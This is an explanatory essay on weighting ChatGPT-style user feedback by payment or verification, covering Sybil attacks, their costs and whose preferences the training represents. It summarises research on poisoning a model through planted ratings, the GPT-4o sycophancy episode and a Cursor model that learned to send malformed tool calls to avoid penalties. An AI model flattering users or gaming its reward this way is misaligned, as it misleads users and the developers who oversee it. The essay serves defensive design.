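# Weighting paid and verified users' feedback, and whose preferences then shape the model

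## How users' feedback trains a model, and why fake accounts matter

Companies that run AI chat models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, let users rate answers with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart, or by picking the better of two. The companies use some of this feedback to train later versions of the model, which then go to all users, including those who never rated anything.

Someone who opens many accounts can submit many ratings and so steer the model's answers. A developer can make this harder by giving more weight to ratings from accounts that pay or whose owners have passed an identity check. But this reduces the influence of all other users, who may want different things from the model. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends first on how ratings affect the model.

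### From a click to a changed model

Meta has published one of the most detailed descriptions of training a model on users' feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

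Developers usually collect a good deal of text along with each rating. Each of Meta's training examples included up to ten turns of conversation before the rated answer. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that rating an answer may put the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out of training otherwise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it. A developer that does this would have to attach any account-based weight before unlinking the conversation.

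The next step is filtering, and Meta did little of it. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the model was right to refuse, so the researchers tried to remove such cases with an automatic safety filter. The gain was marginal, and they kept the data, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety score later in training. Filters can also backfire. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, at first threw out every example in which the model had sent a malformed command to one of its tools (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The model then learned to send malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training didn't penalize those failures.

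Han and colleagues used the remaining data to build a reward model, a second, smaller model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, roughly a hundred times the share in real traffic. This would boost planted hearts as much as honest ones. The reward model predicted hearts well, and its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

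The reward model's scores then take the place of users' ratings during preference tuning, the training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated well. In Meta's setup, the chat model wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training program shifted the chat model towards the best one. Training ran for about 10,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The scoring also covered helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The team trained three versions, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

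Meta tested the three versions on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% in the version with weight 0.1 and by 28% in the version with weight 0.3. The 9.7% gain is less certain than it looks, because the significance test treats every prompt as independent, while one person may send hundreds. Han and colleagues do not report that Meta released either version to all users. At Cursor, the whole cycle from user behaviour to a new live model takes about five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. Cursor learns from signals such as whether users keep the model's edits. It checks each new version against its test suites before release, but five hours leaves little time to notice a coordinated campaign.

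### What the training formula counts

When people choose between two answers, developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Meta used it for the helpfulness score, which came from expert annotators. The formula gives each answer a score $r$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

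With equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as likely as possible. If 600 choices favour A and 400 favour B, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(600/400)$, or about 0.41. Other methods learn from single ratings instead of pairs. They either predict the chance of a thumbs-up, as Meta's heart model does, or directly raise the probability of answers that got a thumbs-up and lower the probability of answers that got a thumbs-down.

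Neither approach accounts for who made each choice, so 600 choices from 600 people produce the same scores as the same 600 choices from one person with a script.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call the second case a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many people by running many accounts. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, on peer-to-peer networks, where computers guard against loss or tampering by keeping copies of data on several other machines. This protection fails if those machines are really one. Douceur distinguishes entities, the real participants, from identities, the names they use, and considers how a participant could know that two identities belong to different entities. The participant can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of identities it has already accepted. Douceur shows that without the agency, the other two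 methods break down in any large system.

A participant can test others by demanding proof of effort, such as solving a computing puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass the test $\rho$ times and appear as $\rho$ identities. The attacker is limited to $\rho$ identities only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If the tests come one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and create any number of identities.

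Vouching is no better at keeping out fake accounts. If $q$ accepted identities are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets $q$ identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like.

In a feedback system, the accounts are the identities and the people behind them are the entities. A sign-up puzzle, such as picking out traffic lights, tests accounts one at a time, so it sets no upper limit on how many one person can create. Unlike a peer-to-peer network, the developer is a central party that can refuse an account, but it doesn't know who its users are and has to rely on a phone company, card issuer or passport office to identify them. Douceur warned that such a body may change its practice for its own reasons and unintentionally remove the protection. His example was a privacy extension to internet addressing that broke a storage system's method of telling machines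 apart.

Having an authority is not enough either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is costly at scale. This matters when choosing a credential, which is anything an account can show to earn weight. One person can hold several payment cards, so requiring payment makes each extra account cost money but doesn't show that it belongs to a new person.

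### How many planted ratings it takes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few hundred false ratings can affect a model that is also trained on honest ones. If they couldn't, Sybil attacks would hardly matter here. A later version of the paper was on the programme of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. The attacker in the study has no special access. It can choose what to ask and how to rate, but the model writes all the answers, so the attacker has to get the model to give a false answer and then rate that answer highly.

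The team used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. They mixed planted ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, tuned the model on the mix, and had it choose between a true statement and the planted false one. In the main series, the false statements were invented financial news, such as a sudden crash in share prices. The model picked the false statement 34% of the time with no planted ratings, and about 81% of the time with 200 planted ratings in a pool of 2,000.

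More honest feedback helped surprisingly little. With 10,000 ordinary ratings and one planted rating for every hundred of them, the model still picked the false statement 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that planted ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do not counteract them. If that is right, a large pool of feedback does little to protect an obscure topic. It should protect better where many honest users rate answers on the same topic, which the experiment did not test. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine quality check might have missed the effect.

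Planted ratings can much more easily get a model to choose a false headline from a pair than to state it unprompted. When the researchers asked the model open questions, planted news and facts about made-up animals had no visible effect in pools of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were planted. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. The study's poster gives 11% for made-up animals and 8% for false news at large volumes. Insecure code was the exception, because 200 planted ratings in a pool of 2,000 were enough for the flaw to appear in 60% of the model's open answers. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new claim. The tuning method also seems to matter. The researchers call the results under a second common method comparable, but they report a success rate of 11%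 for it in the forced choice, against 65% for the same kind of content under the first method.

The experiment was a simulation, and commercial pipelines differ from it in ways that mostly favour the defender. It tuned the model directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model, competing scores for safety and helpfulness, or filters for suspicious accounts. Its pools of ratings were also small. A thousand planted hearts would have been 1% of the 100,000 in Meta's training set, where hearts had a weight of at most 0.3 beside the other scores. Nobody has published a test of a planted campaign against that kind of system, so the experiment doesn't show how many fake ratings would change ChatGPT or Claude.

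It also includes only ratings, not accounts. An attacker can plant 200 ratings from a single account if the developer lets accounts rate without limit, but needs 200 accounts if the developer counts only one rating per account in each round of training. The cost of the attack then depends on what each account costs to open and keep.

### Honest feedback can mislead as well

Even if a developer shut out every fake account, real people's ratings could still make the model worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

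OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and the company went with the users. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Neither post attributes the problem to fake accounts.

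Meta's experiment isolates the effect better, because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Han and colleagues found that people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. As the weight went up, the model began to say goodbye for no reason, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% and then to 2.8%. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight on hearts and by 16% with the higher one. Account weights can reduce the influence of fake users, but checking every user's identity would have changed none of these results, so a developer also needs other safeguards against real users' habits.

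### Equal counting, admission and weighting

The weights in Meta's and OpenAI's descriptions apply to kinds of signal, such as hearts against safety. Neither company mentions a weight that depends on who gave the rating, and whether any developer uses one privately is unknown. Technically it would be a small change. In the Bradley-Terry case, training minimises a sum over all recorded choices, and the developer would multiply each term by a weight $w_i$ for the account behind it:

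$$-\sum_i w_i \log P(\text{the choice recorded in comparison } i)$$

If every account makes one choice, setting all the weights to 1 counts every account equally. Admission gives accounts with the right credential a weight of 1 and excludes the others from the feedback pool by giving them a weight of 0. Weighting keeps every account in the pool but counts some more than others, for example by giving them a weight of 5 instead of 1.

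An invented example shows how the results can differ. A thousand honest people each compare answers A and B, and 600 prefer A. Two hundred of the thousand have verified accounts, and 140 of these people prefer A. An attacker adds 300 unverified accounts that all choose B.

| Rule | Weight for A | Weight for B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people only (the true figure) | 600 | 400 | 60% |
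| Every account counts once | 600 | 700 | 46% |
| Only verified accounts count | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Verified accounts count five times | 1,160 | 940 | 55% |

Counting every account equally lets the attacker reverse the result. Admitting only verified users removes the attacker along with 800 honest people, and it overestimates support for A because verified users like A more than the rest do. The fivefold weight gives the most accurate figure, but partly by luck, since the remaining fake accounts lower the figure while the verified users raise it. If the verified users had preferred B, both errors would have lowered it. The weight also cuts the attacker's influence share (its part of the total feedback weight) from 23% to 14%. The verified users, a fifth of the honest people, end up with 48%.

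If a developer sets no weights, whoever rates the most has the most influence, whether that is an enthusiastic customer or an attacker with a script. This is because training counts each rating once, however many come from the same account. Counting every account equally takes a deliberate step, such as a cap on ratings per account. A developer that also chooses which accounts' feedback to admit, and how much weight to give it, must decide which credentials deserve trust and which people the feedback should represent.

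## Whose feedback is collected, and whom it should represent

The first step in weighting feedback is to name the target population, the group whose views the developer wants to capture. A fivefold weight for paying users can be too high or too low only relative to that group.

In early December 2026, OpenAI told journalists that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), the Russian trade site Sostav's summary of a Bloomberg report. The table shows how much those subscribers' share of influence would depend on which of four possible targets is chosen. It assumes a world population of 8.3 billion and, only for illustration, that a subscriber sends three times as many messages as a free user.

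| Target population | Subscribers' influence share |
|---|---|
| Everyone the model affects, taken as the whole world | 1% |
| All weekly users, each counting once | 8% |
| Users in proportion to their use | 21% |
| Paying customers only | 100% |

### Four possible targets

One argument for counting everyone a model affects is that it can affect people who never use it. A recruiter may use a chat model to sort job applications, for example, including those of applicants who have never opened ChatGPT. Political theorists defend a similar rule for democracies, the all-affected principle, under which people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. But non-users leave no ratings, so weighting the ratings differently cannot give them more influence. A developer that wanted to represent everyone affected would also need to survey non-users, and would have to decide how strongly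 the model must affect someone before that person counts.

Counting all users equally limits feedback to people who have seen the model's answers and gives each of them the same influence over the next version. Han and colleagues prefer users' reactions to expert annotators' judgments, because experts follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may not share everyday users' priorities. But Han and colleagues do not argue that each user should count the same. The main objection to equal counting is that it treats someone who tried the model once like someone who depends on it every day.

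Weighting users by how much they use the model avoids this. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a chatbot on conversations between US adults and its predecessor, Meta's BlenderBot 3. They reason that such data reflects what people ask the model for, and so what they care about. A developer that wants to deliver fewer bad answers would also favor this weighting, because a fault does more harm in a million conversations than in a hundred.

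How often people use a model is a poor guide to what they have at stake. Someone who asks a single question about mixing two medicines may have more at stake than someone who asks for jokes all day. People whom the model serves badly may also stop using it, and so give no further feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found weak evidence of this among programmers using an internal coding assistant at Google. Those who wrote more negative messages to the assistant in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use it in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and many other things affect whether someone keeps using a tool.

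The argument for giving paying customers' feedback more weight is that they help fund the model, and paying every month shows that they value it. But whether someone pays also depends on their income, the local price and whether they have a payment card. Training on subscribers' preferences would also change the answers free users get, and ChatGPT has about eleven free users for every subscriber.

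For a general chat model, counting all users equally is the easiest of the four options to defend, because they can all leave feedback and the developer doesn't have to rank their reasons for using the model. Weighting users by how much they use the product is better for a narrow tool such as a coding assistant, where most people bring similar tasks and have similar amounts at stake.

A developer that wants to count all users equally may still give paid accounts more weight to guard against fake ones. Subscribers' extra influence is then a side effect that the developer should try to correct. If the developer instead believes that subscribers deserve more say, their extra influence is intended. An auditor who sees only the weights can't tell which is the case, so the developer should write down whom the feedback is meant to represent before setting any weights.

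Switching between counting by use and counting by person is technically easy. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, drew two samples of messages from the same group of about 130,000 users, one representing people in proportion to how much they wrote and the other including at most six messages from each person. A developer could cap ratings in the same way, although people with fewer ratings than the cap would still count for less than those who reached it.

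### From the world's population to ChatGPT's users

People in a feedback pool have passed through several stages of selection. To use ChatGPT, a person needs a device and an internet connection, and must live in a country where OpenAI offers the service. OpenAI excludes other countries from its usage statistics but doesn't say how many people have access.

The next stage is using ChatGPT. Its 1.2 billion weekly users are about one in seven of the world's people. In July 2025 it had 700 million, around 10% of the world's adults according to Chatterji and colleagues. Such counts are somewhat higher than the true number of people. The 2025 study could count someone twice if they had two email addresses, or if they were logged out and cleared their cookies or switched devices. It would also count any fake accounts that OpenAI had failed to detect.

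Almost 90% of these users were outside the United States and Canada when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, according to estimates by the tracking firm Sensor Tower in The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. India had about 100 million, second only to the United States, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT records strongest subscriber growth* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, and that the number of users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since 2023. That growth is relative to each region's starting point, so it doesn't mean these regions now have the most users.

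Counting use gives different results from counting people. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares more than 70 countries and reports that use of the model's "thinking capabilities" per person is three times as high in the leading countries as in the lagging ones. OpenAI measures this by the amount of text the model generates while reasoning about a request, so the gap in ordinary messages may be larger or smaller. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per person, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania have been catching up. But an auditor can't tell from a rank what share of the messages, let alone the ratings, comes from each country.

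Use is also uneven across age groups and joining dates. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, Chatterji and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of adults' messages. By August 2026, OpenAI reported that the over-35s' share had risen in almost every country over the past year. Early joiners have consistently sent more messages each than later ones. About 80% of active users in the first few months had typically masculine first names, compared with 48% in June 2025. Counting by use therefore gives extra influence to early joiners, who were mostly male, though the group's present make-up may differ.

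The next stage is signing in. People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024. Chatterji and colleagues describe logged-out users as a minority but don't give a number. A developer cannot apply an account-based weight to these users' feedback.

### What the companies collect

OpenAI trains on conversations from individual ChatGPT plans, both free and paid, unless the user opts out. It doesn't train on Temporary Chats, which leave no history. Its pages on data use don't give the number of people who opt out. The opt-out doesn't cover rated conversations, so the number matters less for those. Users may not know about this exception, because OpenAI's help centre explains it but the rules on its main website, which the company updated in March 2026, don't mention it. Neither source explains what happens when someone rates an answer in a Temporary Chat.

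Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users of the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to let the company train on their chats. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up, and after October 8, 2025 they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic doesn't give the share who agreed, or state whether rating an answer overrides a user's refusal.

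Business customers are mostly missing from the ordinary feedback pool. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, the service other companies use to build its models into their own products. An organisation can opt in, and API customers can share feedback through the Playground, a page for trying out models. Anthropic's consumer training setting likewise doesn't cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. This leaves out many of the highest-paying customers, so a developer that gave paid accounts more weight to hear from its best customers would mostly hear from individual subscribers.

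The 100 million ChatGPT subscribers reported in December include business subscriptions, as Sostav notes, and OpenAI didn't give a split. In February 2026, OpenAI had reported 50 million subscribers and, separately, more than 9 million paid business accounts. Together these make about 59 million, so the total grew by about 70% in ten months, not the 100% that a comparison with the 50 million would suggest. If business subscriptions still make up about 15% of the total, ChatGPT has around 85 million individual subscribers, or 7% of its weekly users.

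Leaving out business plans also changes what the feedback is about. OpenAI warns that the figures in its *Signals individual data*, which covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, and suggest that much programming had moved to the API and to coding tools outside ChatGPT. If so, professional programmers became less well represented in the ordinary ChatGPT pool even as they used OpenAI's models more.

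OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't mention giving extra weight to ratings from subscribers or verified users. Since July 2026, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* has allowed it to ask consumers to confirm their age or identity, so it could link at least some accounts to a verified identity. The document gives safety and security as the reasons, and doesn't mention feedback or how many users Anthropic has verified.

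### How few people rate answers

Most people who reach this stage still leave no ratings. The table compares four products. The ChatGPT figure is an estimate, and the Meta AI figure covers only hearts.

| Product | When | Share of answers with a rating |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | August to November 2022 | about 4.5% |
| Google's internal coding assistant | March to May 2025 | 0.6% |
| Meta AI | paper from 2025 | 0.1% |
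| ChatGPT | June 2024 to June 2025 | very roughly 0.1% |

The ChatGPT estimate combines two figures from the study by Chatterji and colleagues. They sampled one in every 10,000 conversations over a year and found about 60,000 rated answers, which suggests about 600 million across the whole service. Daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion over the same year, so users sent roughly 560 billion messages. Dividing 600 million by 560 billion gives about 0.1%. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers kept only ratings that the user followed with another message.

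In July 2025 the average weekly user sent about 26 messages a week. At one rating per thousand messages, that user would rate an answer about once every nine months. Most users would therefore contribute no ratings to any short round of training, however the developer weighted their accounts.

The other studies also suggest that most users never rate anything. Xu and colleagues report that 31% of BlenderBot 3's users ever rated a message. At Google, Nam and colleagues studied 372 programmers over nine weeks and found about 200 ratings in about 120 conversations. Even if each of those conversations came from a different person, only about a third of the programmers can have rated anything. The sample excluded the less active half of the assistant's users, so it wasn't full of people who had tried the tool only once.

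People who click may differ from those who don't, and the conversations they click on may be unusual. Han and colleagues observed that hearts on Meta AI cluster in personal writing, recommendations and "AI bonding". In the 2025 study, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. If ChatGPT ratings cluster in the same way, a small share of its use would have a large influence on its training. The two products have different users and buttons, so OpenAI would have to check its own logs to find out. People also rated less when they were trying to provoke the model. Users gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of BlenderBot 3's messages in more hostile conversations, compared with 2.6% in ordinary ones.

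It's harder to tell whether silent users are less satisfied. On ChatGPT, 86% of ratings were thumbs-up. At Google, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of programmers' follow-up messages. About 7% of all messages were negative and only 1% were positive, so unhappy users may be complaining to the model without rating its responses. But Chatterji and colleagues used a similar method on ChatGPT and found more than four good interactions for every bad one by July 2025. Their classifier agreed only slightly with human judges, who didn't agree much with each other either.

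Reading the tone of messages would include more people than ratings do, because at Google it picked up a signal in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times as many as the rating buttons did. Developers would still need to guard against fake accounts, since a script can write a grateful or angry message as easily as it can click a rating button.

### Heavy users and subscribers

The evidence that ratings come disproportionately from heavy users is indirect. OpenAI reports that the typical power user uses seven times as much of the model's thinking capabilities as the typical user. This measures computing effort, not how many messages power users send or how often they rate. People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI reports that they send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. That figure excludes people who sent no messages for 28 days after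 opening an account.

Suppose, for example, that one user in ten sends seven times as many messages as each of the others, and everyone rates one answer in a thousand. The heavy users would then supply 44% of the ratings. They would supply 61% if they rated twice as large a share of the answers they received as other users did, and 28% if they rated half as large a share. A developer can use its own records to calculate the actual share of ratings that comes from the most active tenth of accounts.

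Suppose 7% of users have an individual subscription, they send three times as many messages as free users, and everyone rates equally often per message. Subscribers would supply 18% of the ratings before the developer applied any weights. Giving each subscriber's rating five times the weight of a free user's would raise their share to 53%. If the developer first capped ratings so that every account counted equally, the same weight would give subscribers a 27% share.

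The effect on countries depends on where subscribers live, and the reports of 100 million subscribers don't give numbers by country. India had about 11% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2026. If people there subscribed at half the average rate, and subscribers everywhere rated equally often, India's share of influence would fall to less than 6% in a pool made up only of subscribers. OpenAI sells a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, for about $5 a month according to The Decoder, which may narrow any gap in subscription rates. If the developer gave every paid plan the same weight, an attacker could also buy that weight for less.

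## What payment costs an attacker and whom it leaves out

A subscription payment hinders fake accounts mainly by making each one cost money. It doesn't show whose account it is, since a parent may pay for a child and an employer for a dozen staff.

Requiring payment also places more of a burden on honest users than requiring other credentials does. Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that most honest people already have an email address or a phone number. A site that asks for one barely inconveniences them, while an attacker has to get a new one for every account. But a free user who has to subscribe before their ratings count pays the full price, just as an attacker does for each fake account.

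### Where the money goes

Payment deters an attacker only if the attacker doesn't get the money back. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to markets where AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, buy online services. The researchers work at Circle, which issues a digital dollar that many of these agents pay with. In their model, a payment of value $w$ with a transaction fee of $\epsilon$ costs the attacker $w+\epsilon$ if it goes to an outsider, but only $\epsilon$ if it goes to another of the attacker's accounts. If a market ranks sellers by their number of customers, a seller can invent $n$ customers for $n\epsilon$.

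Ramji and colleagues propose letting a buyer add to a seller's rating only if that buyer has also paid sellers that the person reading the rating already uses. To raise a rating, an attacker then has to spend money at those sellers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a common method that recommends whatever similar customers use.

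The price of a ChatGPT or Claude subscription goes to the developer, so an attacker who pays for one normally loses the whole amount. The attacker can avoid this loss by using a stolen card, getting a refund after rating or signing up through a free offer. A developer can partly address this by counting an account's ratings only after the refund period has passed.

### A formula for the cost of an attack

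Huang and colleagues worked with the developers of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and the researchers estimated what an attacker would have to spend to move a model up or down. Their formula is:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{fixed}}$$

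Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, such as votes, and $m$ is the most actions one account can perform. The attack therefore needs $N/m$ accounts, rounded up. The formula multiplies that number by the cost of each account, then adds the cost of the actions and a fixed cost.

In the Chatbot Arena case, the fixed cost was $440, for training a program to recognise which model wrote an answer. Without defences, one account could cast every vote for almost nothing more, so the whole attack would cost about $440. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, including bot detection, and the attack was only simulated.

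A site can raise an attacker's total cost by making accounts more expensive, allowing fewer actions per account, or making each action harder, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is difficult for automated programs. Limits on actions don't affect honest users until they reach them. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' activity, such as the median. For ratings of a chat model, the limit could be very low, because the average weekly ChatGPT user rates roughly one answer every nine months. A limit of one or two ratings a month would affect few honest people.

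Some defences that protect a leaderboard would protect training feedback less. Huang and colleagues estimate that rejecting repeated prompts would cost the attacker about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to train a new program to recognise the model for each prompt. Someone rating ChatGPT already knows which company's model is answering and can have another model reword the prompt for almost nothing. That attacker also wastes less effort, because they don't have to wait for the right model to appear. In the simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 prompts, because the site picked models at random.

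### A narrow campaign and a broad one

Suppose an attacker needs 250 to 1,000 planted ratings to change a model's answers on one obscure subject. That range is an assumption. Hillel and colleagues found a significant effect from about 100 planted ratings on a small open model, but there is no published figure for a commercial one. If the developer counts only subscribers' ratings, and at most ten from each account in a round of training, the attacker needs 25 to 100 accounts and must keep them open for one month.

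A broad campaign, such as making the model friendlier to one political party on every subject, would have to compete with a far larger number of honest ratings. The table assumes it takes 500,000 accounts with ten ratings each. The table leaves out the cost of each rating and the fixed cost, which should be small for someone who can write a script.

| Attack | Accounts | At $20 a month each | At $5 a month each |
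|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 250 ratings | 25 | $500 | $125 |
| Narrow, 1,000 ratings | 100 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Broad, 5 million ratings | 500,000 | $10 million | $2.5 million |

The figure of 500,000 accounts is a guess, but that many accounts could supply a substantial share of the feedback. If ChatGPT's roughly 85 million individual subscribers each rate one answer every nine months, they produce about 9.4 million ratings a month. Five million planted ratings would then make up 35% of the total. If subscribers rate three times as often, the planted share falls to 15%. The attacker might also have to continue the campaign through several rounds of training, and half a million new accounts with similar habits would be hard to hide.

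Payment therefore does much more to prevent a broad campaign than a narrow one. Few attackers can spend $10 million a month, but a small business that wants the model to recommend its product could afford $2,000, as could a trader who would profit from a false report about a share price. The subscription costs the same however much the false answer is worth to the attacker.

For narrow attacks, a lower limit on ratings per account matters more than any likely change in price. If the developer counts one rating per account instead of ten, the attacker needs 250 to 1,000 accounts at $20 each, or $5,000 to $20,000 in total. With a limit of 100, the attack takes 3 to 10 accounts and costs $60 to $200. If the developer finds and removes half of the fake accounts before training, the attacker has to open twice as many.

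These measures can raise an attacker's costs only to a limited extent, because the attacker can hire real subscribers instead of opening accounts. Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop a rich attacker who does this. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) mentions people on Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs, who offered to write fake hotel reviews for $5. If subscribers would rate an answer for the same fee, 250 to 1,000 ratings would cost $1,250 to $5,000, even with a limit of one rating per account.

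The sums also hold only if free accounts' ratings don't count at all. If they count, but for less than subscribers' ratings, the attacker can choose whichever kind of account gives more weight for the money. For example, if a $20 subscription carries a weight of 5 and a free account a weight of 1, a unit of weight costs $4 through subscriptions. An attacker who can open free accounts for $1 each would use those instead. The extra weight would still help against the attack, because honest subscribers' ratings would count for more than the fake ones.

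### Review sites that count only buyers

Review sites provide some evidence of what happens when a service accepts feedback only from people who have paid. Mayzlin and colleagues compared TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews of 2,931 hotels in American cities in October 2011. Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia, an online travel agency, accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a booking, and the card payment also helped Expedia identify the reviewer, which made a cheat more likely to be caught.

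The researchers looked for patterns across hotels instead of trying to pick out individual fakes. They reasoned that an independent hotel with a small owner has the strongest incentive to cheat, because a large owner or chain that gets caught damages the reputation of all its hotels. If small independents do post fake reviews where it is easy, they should have unusually many five-star reviews on TripAdvisor compared with Expedia, and their neighbours should have unusually many bad ones.

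The data largely fitted this prediction. The researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next to a small independent had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbours. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site, so each estimate is about 5% or 6% of the total. The estimates assume that users of the two sites judge small hotels in the same way. They also cover only the difference between groups of hotels, so the full number of fakes may be higher.

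The average hotel had 42 reviews and a score of 3.95 stars on Expedia, compared with about three times as many reviews and 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor. Fakes on the estimated scale explain only part of the gap in scores, because removing six one-star reviews from an average TripAdvisor hotel would raise its score to only about 3.65. Much of the rest may come from differences between the two sites' customers. A developer that compared paying users' ratings with everyone's would have the same problem, because a gap could come from fewer fakes, different people or both.

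According to Steamworks Documentation's *User Reviews*, anyone who has played a game through Steam, Valve's shop for PC games, can publish a review of it, but only reviews from accounts that bought the game on Steam count towards its score. Reviews from people who bought the game elsewhere and activated it on Steam with a product key don't count.

GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam alters review system, irritates indies* reports that Valve introduced this rule in 2016 because some game developers were using free keys on alternate accounts to praise their own games. The keys cost those developers nothing, just as an attacker who sends payments between their own accounts loses only the fees. GameSpot's *Steam Updates Reviews System, Will Ban Developers Who Inflate Review Scores* reports that Valve had found at least 160 games where the share of positive reviews was much higher among key users than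 among direct buyers. Valve accepted that this could have legitimate causes, such as loyal supporters who had funded the game on Kickstarter.

Trusted Reviews reports that the rule would move about 14% of Steam's catalogue into a different score category, some games up and others down. If the rule had removed only developers' fake praise, scores should only have fallen. The rises suggest that it also removed honest criticism or attacks by rivals.

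Most people with an honest opinion of a hotel or a paid game have paid somebody for it. Chat models are different, and a rule that counted only ChatGPT's subscribers would ignore most of the people who could give the developer honest feedback.

### Proof of payment that nobody checks

A claim of payment is weak evidence unless someone verifies it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents that runs on several blockchains (shared public ledgers). Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for an agent's service, but the system neither requires nor checks it. On Base, the blockchain with the most feedback, only 770 of about 122,800 feedback records claimed a payment by mid-May 2026.

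Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as likely Sybil accounts if their first funds came from the same source. This method may also flag unrelated people, such as customers of the same currency exchange. On Base, it flagged 92.6% of the records that included a claim of payment and the same share of those with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. A claim of payment therefore did not help separate honest feedback from suspected fakes.

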